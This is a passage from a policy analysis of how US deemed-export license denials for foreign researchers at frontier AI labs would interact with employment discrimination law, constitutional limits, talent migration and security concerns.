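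The difference in penalties still gives a nervous lab a reason to exclude too many people. In July 2026 the maximum civil penalty for one unlawful job advertisement was $4,730, according to the Justice Department's *Settlements and Lawsuits*, while the maximum for one unlicensed release under the EAR is roughly $374,000. In a discrimination case, a judge can also order the lab to hire a rejected applicant with back pay, which could be expensive given AI researchers' salaries.

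That kind of caution could make license denials slow a lab more than BIS intended. In the middle estimate, 30 of every 100 technical staff would need a license, and about 39 more would have foreign undergraduate degrees but not need a license. Many of those 39 probably hold green cards, so a citizens-only rule would keep the lab from hiring a large additional group of researchers.

### What a lab may ask, and when

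A lab has to know which of its staff are foreign persons before it can comply with a license requirement. Discrimination law allows it to ask, but limits whom it can ask and how it can use the answers.

The Justice Department advises employers to check export status only for workers whose positions involve controlled items, and to tell them the reason. Its *Settlement Agreement* with Honda Aircraft forbade questions about specific citizenship status or national origin for any other job. A lab could therefore question few people if BIS controlled only model weights. If BIS controlled training methods, the lab could justify questioning nearly everyone in research, but not staff such as accountants.

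The guidance doesn't specify when to do the export check. Waiting until after a job offer is safest, because a rejected applicant then can't claim that she was turned down for her answer. But the lab may hire someone whose license BIS later refuses.

| Stage | What a lab can do | What could break the law |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisement | Mention that the work involves controlled technology | Claim that export law limits the job to citizens |
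| Interview | Ask every applicant about permission to work and need for visa sponsorship | Ask only applicants who seem foreign |
| After an offer, if the job involves controlled items | Ask for proof of citizenship or immigration status, and give the reason | Demand a foreign passport from a green-card holder |
| Work-authorization check (Form I-9) | Accept any valid documents the worker chooses from the official lists | Insist on documents that prove citizenship |
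| Before access to controlled files | Obtain any license needed, or withhold the files | Fire a green-card holder to avoid the question |

The last two checks need separate paperwork. The Justice Department advises employers to use Form I-9 generally only for checking permission to work, even though it would be the quickest way to list the staff who need licenses. It also advises them to keep export records separately and never to write export notes on the form. An employee can show the same green card for both checks, as long as the employer asks for it in separate processes.

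A lab that waited for an is-informed letter before building its export records would have to do this work within hours. It would do better to collect the information in advance for jobs that plausibly involve controlled technology. It has to settle the question early for new visa holders anyway, because the visa petition includes an export statement. Upadhyay advises employers to bring their immigration lawyers and export specialists together before filing a petition.

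### Title VII and the engineer who needs a license

Section 1324b, which forbids citizenship-status discrimination, applies only to hiring, recruitment and firing. Title VII also covers pay, promotion and working conditions, so it can apply when a lab moves a researcher off a project. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer must show some harm from it, but the harm need not be significant.

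Title VII treats national origin and citizenship differently. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court allowed a Texas clothing company to refuse to hire a Mexican citizen because she was not a U.S. citizen. Most of the company's workers were of Mexican origin, so it wasn't excluding people on that basis. The Court added that a citizenship rule would be unlawful if its purpose or effect was to discriminate by national origin.

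A lab that withheld controlled files from the Chinese engineer because BIS had refused her license would have a strong defense, since federal law forbade the release. Its defense would be weaker if it fired every Chinese employee as soon as BIS announced a control, without applying for any licenses, and kept French employees who also needed them, because the firings would be the lab's own choice and would follow national origin almost exactly. A lab that excluded a Canadian citizen because she was born in Shanghai would have no excuse under the EAR, since BIS dropped its country-of-birth proposal in 2006.

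Employers sometimes invoke two exceptions in Title VII. One allows national origin to be a job requirement where it is necessary to the business. The other applies when a person has not met a national-security requirement for holding a position or entering the premises. According to JD Supra's *Export Control HR Pitfalls to Avoid*, many companies relied on these exceptions for decades to reserve jobs for Americans, but the Justice Department has rejected them where an employer refuses foreign nationals merely to comply with the EAR or ITAR. The security exception looks more plausible once BIS has refused a license for a job that consists entirely of controlled work.

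Visa holders may have another claim under 42 U.S.C. 1981, a civil-rights statute. Some federal courts have held that it bars private employers from rejecting people for being noncitizens. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in a suit against Meta that the statute also protects citizens from employers who prefer visa holders. A lab that changed its hiring in response to an export control could therefore face suits from either group.

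### Federal enforcement since 2025

Federal agencies are currently more interested in employers who favor visa holders. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, said in February 2025 that it would "rigorously enforce" the law against companies that prefer non-American workers, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*. EEOC's *Discrimination Against American Workers Is Against the Law* (2025) treats preferring workers with a particular visa status as possible national-origin discrimination. That stretches the distinction in *Espinoza*, since people on the same visa come from many countries.

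The Justice Department revived its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative in 2025 and had reached 13 settlements under it by August 2026. The thirteenth was with OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig, for $3.2 million. According to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, the companies had discouraged Americans from applying for jobs they wanted to fill with visa holders whose green cards they were sponsoring. Among other steps, OpenAI left the jobs off its public careers site, demanded paper applications by mail and advertised on the radio late at night. The case involved fewer than ten jobs, but the settlement included a $2 million back-pay fund.

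Employment discrimination law limits labs' ability to sponsor foreign staff for green cards as soon as they join, which is one of the easiest ways to avoid deemed-export controls. Most employer sponsorship requires the company to advertise the job and show that it could not find a qualified American. A lab that rushed dozens of researchers through sham searches could expect an investigation. The EB-1 category requires no such search, so it would be safer and faster for researchers who qualify.

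Federal officials still protect noncitizens from employment discrimination. In June 2026 the appliance maker Whirlpool agreed to pay $125,000 in penalties and set up a $100,000 back-pay fund after demanding unnecessary documents from refugees and other noncitizens. But President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern neutral rules that fall more heavily on one group. A lab's refusal to hire anyone who needed a license would be such a rule if it mostly excluded Chinese and Indian applicants. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact cases.

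### California law

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, whose Fair Employment and Housing Act also forbids discrimination based on race, ancestry or national origin. A worker has three years to complain to the state, compared with 180 days to file a charge under section 1324b. California doesn't cap punitive damages or damages for emotional harm, whereas Title VII limits them to a combined $300,000 per person at the largest employers. The state could also pursue a lab over a hiring policy that federal officials hadn't objected to.

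The California act makes an exception for "applicable security regulations" of the United States, which would probably cover a lab that withheld files because the EAR required it. State regulations forbid discrimination by immigration status unless the employer proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that federal immigration law requires it, but they don't mention export law. California cannot force a lab to make a release that federal law prohibits. A lab that refused to hire any visa holders would be harder to defend, because the EAR doesn't require that.

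California also limits how a lab can investigate its staff. Under the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to check someone's background must describe the inquiry in writing and get the person's written permission. The person can ask for a copy of the report. In Senate testimony cited by Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, said these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. An investigator who suspects an employee of being in contact with a foreign intelligence service doesn't want to show that employee the evidence.

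A lab could research an employee's background itself, but California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) would still generally require it to give her copies of any public records it collects. Just Security proposes that Congress override ICRAA and similar state laws only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Under current law, a lab can ask an employee about her foreign contacts, but it cannot easily verify her answers in secret. If it questions only its Chinese staff, it risks a national-origin discrimination claim.

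### What limits the government itself

Title VII and section 1324b apply to BIS as an employer but not to its licensing decisions. An engineer who believed BIS had refused her license because she was Chinese would have to rely on the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to give equal protection of the law to everyone living in the country, including visa holders.

Courts closely scrutinize most state laws that disadvantage noncitizens but usually defer to federal ones, because Congress and the president control immigration and foreign affairs. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal law that denied some Medicare coverage to noncitizens with less than five years' residence.

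Courts are just as lenient when officials distinguish between nationalities. During the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, the government required Iranian students in the United States to report to immigration officials and prove their legal status. In *Narenji v. Civiletti*, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order because it had a rational basis. The Supreme Court applied a similarly lenient test in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), when it upheld limits on entry from several mostly Muslim countries despite the president's earlier statements about Muslims. *Narenji* is the closer comparison because the engineer, like the students, already lives in the United States.

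An ordinary policy of refusing licenses to Chinese nationals would very probably pass this test. The government could point to China's efforts to acquire American technology, and a judge would be unlikely to question its assessment. Courts treat security clearances in much the same way. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that a civil-service board could not review the reasons for a denial.

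The engineer's best precedent is probably *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong*, which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Diaz*. The Civil Service Commission, which ran federal hiring, had barred nearly all noncitizens from civil-service jobs. The Court struck down the rule by five votes to four. The government had defended it partly on foreign-policy grounds, including the president's need for bargaining power in treaty negotiations, but the commission had no responsibility for foreign policy. The justices suggested that the outcome might have been different if Congress or the president had imposed the bar, and President Ford imposed one by executive order a few months later.

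BIS has a much stronger claim to authority than the commission did, because Congress made it responsible for national security and foreign policy in export licensing, though not expressly for the pace of American AI research. If the record showed that officials refused licenses to slow a lab, the engineer could argue that BIS, like the commission, was burdening noncitizens for a purpose outside its job. The argument is untested, and a president could weaken it by ordering the policy himself and giving a security reason.

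The government would find it much harder to defend license denials based on ancestry than denials based on citizenship. Refusing to license anyone of Chinese descent, whatever their citizenship, would be a racial classification, which courts almost always strike down. A test based on birthplace would fall somewhere between the two, because it would treat a Canadian citizen as Chinese for having been born in China, which she did not choose.

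### Nationality as a measure of risk

Even a lawful nationality rule may be a poor way to find dangerous people. The deemed-export rule requires a license for a Chinese researcher who has spent ten years in California and has no ties to her government, but not for an American colleague who is deep in debt and willing to sell secrets. Just Security would instead judge people by their contacts and conduct, and warns that presuming every foreign national to be a risk would drive away the people who built the labs' lead.

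Defenders of the rule can reply that a government has more power over its own citizens than over other people. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese citizens to support state intelligence work, and officials can pressure their relatives who still live in China. Citizenship is also quick to verify, whereas foreign contacts are hard to check, especially under California law. Nationality determines only who must apply, and BIS officials can then consider each applicant's history.

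That last reply depends on officials being willing to approve people who pose little risk. Under a blanket policy of refusal, individual review would not change the outcome. If the policy's purpose were to slow the lab, the debate about risk would hardly matter. Officials would refuse a French safety researcher and a suspected spy for the same reason, because both help the lab work faster.

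## Weighing the loss of talent against the security gain

A refused license would keep the French safety researcher away from her lab's controlled files, but she could still do similar research for someone else. If a foreign company hired her, the refusal would slow her old lab and speed up the new one. Officials have never refused deemed-export licenses on the scale needed to slow AI, so nobody knows how often this would happen. The closest evidence comes from visa limits, a wave of prosecutions that frightened Chinese-born scientists, and data on where AI researchers choose to work.

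### What companies did when visas ran short

In 2004 the number of new H-1B visas available to private companies fell from 195,000 a year to 65,000. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), by the economist Britta Glennon, examines how American multinationals responded, using visa records and the Commerce Department's confidential surveys of their foreign offices. Companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers increased employment in those offices by 27% more than other companies did, according to *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), NBER's summary of her work.

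Those companies might have been expanding abroad anyway, so Glennon also looked at 2007 and 2008, when applications far exceeded the cap and the government chose among them by lottery. The number of visas a company received then depended partly on luck, and companies that were unlucky in the lottery still grew more abroad. The average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for each rejected visa, and the most globalized ones hired 0.9. Most of the growth was in China, India and Canada, and the effect was strongest at companies that did a lot of research.

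A visa cap restricts only where a person works, so frontier labs with foreign offices would mostly respond to one by moving the work. When Microsoft moved jobs to Vancouver, it could send its new staff there the same code their colleagues in Seattle used. License refusals differ because a lab would need a license to send controlled training code to Vancouver if the control covered Canada.

That blocks the simplest workaround but leaves at least two others. Under a control that covered only China, the Chinese engineer would count as Canadian once she became a permanent resident of Canada, which can take far less time than getting a green card. Her lab could move her to a Canadian office, wait, and then give her the files again. The temporary 0Y521 controls would allow the same thing, because they don't require licenses for Canada. Officials could prevent this by counting past nationalities,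 as the arms rules do.

A lab could also let a foreign office do its own research. The EAR generally doesn't cover technology developed abroad without controlled American technology. A London team could start from published methods, develop better ones and send them to the San Francisco office, as long as that office sent no controlled technology back. The arrangement would be awkward, and the London team would repeat work its American colleagues had already done, but the lab would still recover some of the lost research.

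The rule does much less to restrict researchers who leave the United States. A researcher who joins a company in Paris cannot lawfully share controlled code she saw in California, but BIS is unlikely to find out if she describes it to a colleague. Much of what makes her valuable, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running, is probably not controlled technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal paper, argues that breakthroughs in AI rarely stay within one company or country because researchers move so often.

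### How many would leave

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to pursue economic espionage and technology theft linked to China. It brought more than 20 cases against scientists of Chinese descent, most of which ended in acquittals or hung juries, according to Physics World. The department ended the program in early 2022.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used the addresses on more than 2.3 million scientific papers to track scientists with Chinese surnames who began publishing in the United States and later moved abroad. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, according to SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a Stanford summary of the study. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48% to 67%. But Chinese universities were also offering better jobs in those years, and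 the pandemic disrupted careers everywhere, so the initiative can't account for the whole increase. More than 1,000 of those who left in 2021 were life scientists, so the figures are a loose guide to departures among AI researchers.

"Caught in the Crossfire" reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving the country. People worried about the Justice Department's China Initiative were probably more likely to respond, and many who consider leaving stay.

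AI researchers mostly stayed through the same period. Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced, ten had moved to Chinese institutions by late 2025 and three to other countries. Departure rates are somewhat higher over longer periods. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced people who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities and kept publishing. About 10% had left the United States within five years and 25% within 15. For AI, the 15-year figure was between 20% and 30%.

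These people could generally continue their work in the United States. A refused license would take that work away, which is a much stronger reason to leave than general unease. The losses would probably exceed the 13% that Sheehan and Zhuang found over six years, but the evidence doesn't support a precise estimate. An engineer waiting for a green card, though, would have a strong reason to stay.

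### Fewer arrivals

Recruiting has already become harder. Carnegie China, a think tank, examined 10,280 authors from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The share working in the United States fell from 46.4% in 2022 to 34.2% in 2025, while China's share rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Among authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees, 69% worked in China, up from 57%, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). This is another reason to distrust version 3.0 of MacroPolo's tracker, which puts most researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees in the United States.

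Conference papers probably exaggerate the American decline, because frontier labs now keep much of their best work secret. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also shows a decline using different data, which track AI authors and inventors moving into and out of each country but exclude talent in China. In 2025, more of them still moved to the United States than left, but the net inflow was 92% below its 2022 peak. The drop probably has several causes, including visa policy and better jobs elsewhere.

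License refusals would add to this loss by discouraging some foreign students from coming, and counts of departures don't include people who never came. A Chinese student choosing a doctoral program would know that the labs might not be able to use her skills for years after she graduated. The career office at Tsinghua University in Beijing has already seen the share of engineering graduates applying to American doctoral programs fall from about 50% before the pandemic to about 20%, according to 이's article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*.

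### Where they would work instead

Denying a license would slow frontier AI most if the researcher stayed in the United States and took other work, such as a job on a product team or at a company that applies AI to medicine. Her skills would still be useful, but she would no longer be improving the most capable models, and she would take no secrets abroad.

Denying a researcher a license would slow the frontier too if she took a university job, though less. Universities have far fewer chips than frontier labs, so she could run only small experiments. But she would publish her findings, and every lab in the world could use them, including the one that had lost her. American companies would still benefit if the university were abroad. Shvadron and colleagues found that when scientists left the United States, the American share of patent citations to their research fell from about 70% to 50%,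 while their new country's share rose only from 2% to 10%.

If researchers who were denied licenses joined a well-funded European or Canadian AI company, their work would mostly just move. A French researcher could do much of her San Francisco work at Mistral, a Paris company that trains its own models. If her new employer was further from the frontier than her old one, her work might not advance the most capable models for some time. But it would bring a competitor closer to them, and the American government's only power over that company's training runs would be its control of chips.

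A move to a Chinese lab would have similar effects, and it would also give know-how to the country that American export controls are mainly meant to hold back. Suppose five American labs each bar 240 researchers, and 520 of these 1,200 people are Chinese, in line with the middle estimate of labs' workforces. If 10% of the Chinese researchers joined four Chinese labs with 1,000 researchers each, those labs would work less than 1% faster, by the same square-root rule as before. If half of them went, the Chinese labs would work about 3% faster, while the American labs would slow by about 9%. Worldwide progress would probably still slow, since the American labs are ahead, but their lead would shrink.

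That calculation treats every researcher as average, and the people who go to China often aren't. Of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, two founded companies and two took leading jobs at large technology companies. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that some rankings placed alongside the flagships of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). License rules didn't drive Yang out, since he turned down American employers to start a company. But his career shows how much one returnee can matter.

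### China's recruiters

Chinese employers would quickly approach barred researchers. According to the Segye Ilbo, the Financial Times reported in April 2026 that three headhunters had helped about 30 AI researchers move from the United States to China in the previous 12 months, up from single digits the year before. That is few compared with the thousands who work at American labs, though other researchers must have moved without these headhunters. Several recent recruits were senior. Wu Yonghui left Google after 17 years to lead basic AI research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent.

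The job often attracts recruits as much as the pay does. Tencent put Yao in charge of its foundation-model department in July 2026, according to VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì*. Such recruits don't always stay, and another Tencent hire, from a lab in Singapore, reportedly left within nine months.

The Chinese government has its own programs for recruiting researchers. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008, and Beijing stopped promoting it publicly after American investigators began looking into its members. Reuters reported in 2023 that Qiming, a similar but newer program, typically offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, or roughly $420,000 to $700,000. Just Security notes that Beijing also recruits leading researchers with no ties to China, so the French researcher might get an offer too.

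Moving to China can be hard to reverse. InfoCom reports that new rules let Chinese authorities stop citizens from leaving for months or years if they break Chinese export controls in a way that threatens the country's industrial or technological security. Researchers who had worked at a leading Chinese lab would have to consider that risk before returning to China, and some may stay in America because of it.

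### What thieves have taken

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is a strong example for defenders of strict controls. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, in 2022 and 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software behind Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account. Prosecutors showed that he had been setting up an AI company in China. He had also applied to a government-backed talent program in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure.

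The deemed-export rule might have stopped Ding. Some of the documents described AI chips, a subject on the control list, so Google may have needed a license to show them to him if he was a foreign person. Denying the license would have kept him away from at least those files. The Justice Department called him a Chinese national, but he would not count as a foreign person under the rule if he held a green card.

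Denying licenses would not have prevented other thefts. The New York Times reported that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and copied discussions of its technology, and that OpenAI's executives believed he had no ties to a foreign government. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. License rules don't stop hackers, don't apply to Americans, and don't cover secrets that pass from one American lab to another.

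The public cases probably understate how often lab secrets are stolen, because labs have little reason to disclose thefts and a good spy may never be caught. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that some of the industry's secrets were worth $100 million and were only a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought some might be succeeding. An employee could memorize a few lines of code without copying any file, so logs and locked servers would not be enough to protect them.

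Taking away someone's access can also backfire. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech, lost his American security clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties. When he tried to leave, the government held him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile program. Speaking about the China Initiative, Princeton computer scientist Kai Li told Physics World that losing talent was itself causing national-security problems.

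The security gained by refusing licenses depends on which researchers leave. If most of the barred researchers stayed in America, refusals would cut off some spies' access to the labs with a modest loss of talent. If many went to China, they would legally take with them much of what a spy would have had to steal.

### The national laboratories

Some senators want to go further at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, whose research ranges from nuclear weapons to AI. In June 2026 Republicans Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Mike Lee of Utah wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright to object to Chinese nationals working there. They counted about 2,100 formal jobs held by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025, 1,300 long-term research assignments and 1,900 short visits, according to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026). Chinese nationals also used the laboratories'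 shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely.

Cotton and Lee called this a "systemic exposure" to an adversary. They cited China's intelligence law and asked whether the department would also limit Chinese participation in unclassified research. In March 2025, they introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, which would restrict access for nationals of adversarial countries. IANS's report on the letter describes the risk but no specific theft, and the senators' figures measure access rather than harm.

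The government owns most of the national laboratories, so it can decide who enters them without refusing anyone a license. It controls a private lab's work only where export law applies. The two policies would also affect each other, because an AI scientist who lost her place at Oak Ridge National Laboratory would be an obvious recruit for a frontier lab unless BIS had barred her there as well.

The senators are worried about China and a few other countries, and nothing in their letter would justify refusing the French researcher. In the middle estimate, a China-only control would slow a lab's research by about 4%, compared with 9% for a worldwide one. Officials who wanted the larger slowdown would need another reason to refuse researchers from the remaining countries.

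### What each side wants

The labs want to keep their foreign researchers, and OpenAI and others have lobbied the government to let them. This is in the labs' interest, though they do also worry about spies. They have resisted a bar based on nationality but have been more willing to accept help with security.

Some of the strongest calls for security don't focus on nationality. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the labs were nowhere near able to protect their secrets from China. He wanted severe vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom for key staff to leave. These measures would also apply to Americans, and limits on leaving would address the main weakness of refusing licenses. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the think tank RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and recommends giving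 fewer people access to them, which a lab can do without considering citizenship.

Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, argues that restricting educational exchange with China harms America's supply of talent more than it harms China. His argument is about students and researchers generally and applies to AI labs only indirectly, because most of their foreign recruits come through American universities. Just Security takes a similar view of the labs' own foreign staff.

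People who want AI slowed for safety reasons have mostly asked for measures other than license denials. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called in Time magazine in 2023 for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs and advised governments to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests". Denying licenses because of researchers' nationality frames AI as such a conflict. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao was among its early signers.

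Someone who cares only about slowing the frontier could still favor refusing licenses, because the most capable models would arrive a little later as long as the leading labs are American and most barred researchers stay in the United States. The case against refusals is that as Chinese labs get closer, American officials would become less willing to accept any slowdown at home, and the researchers who had gone to China would not be bound by any later American limit on training.
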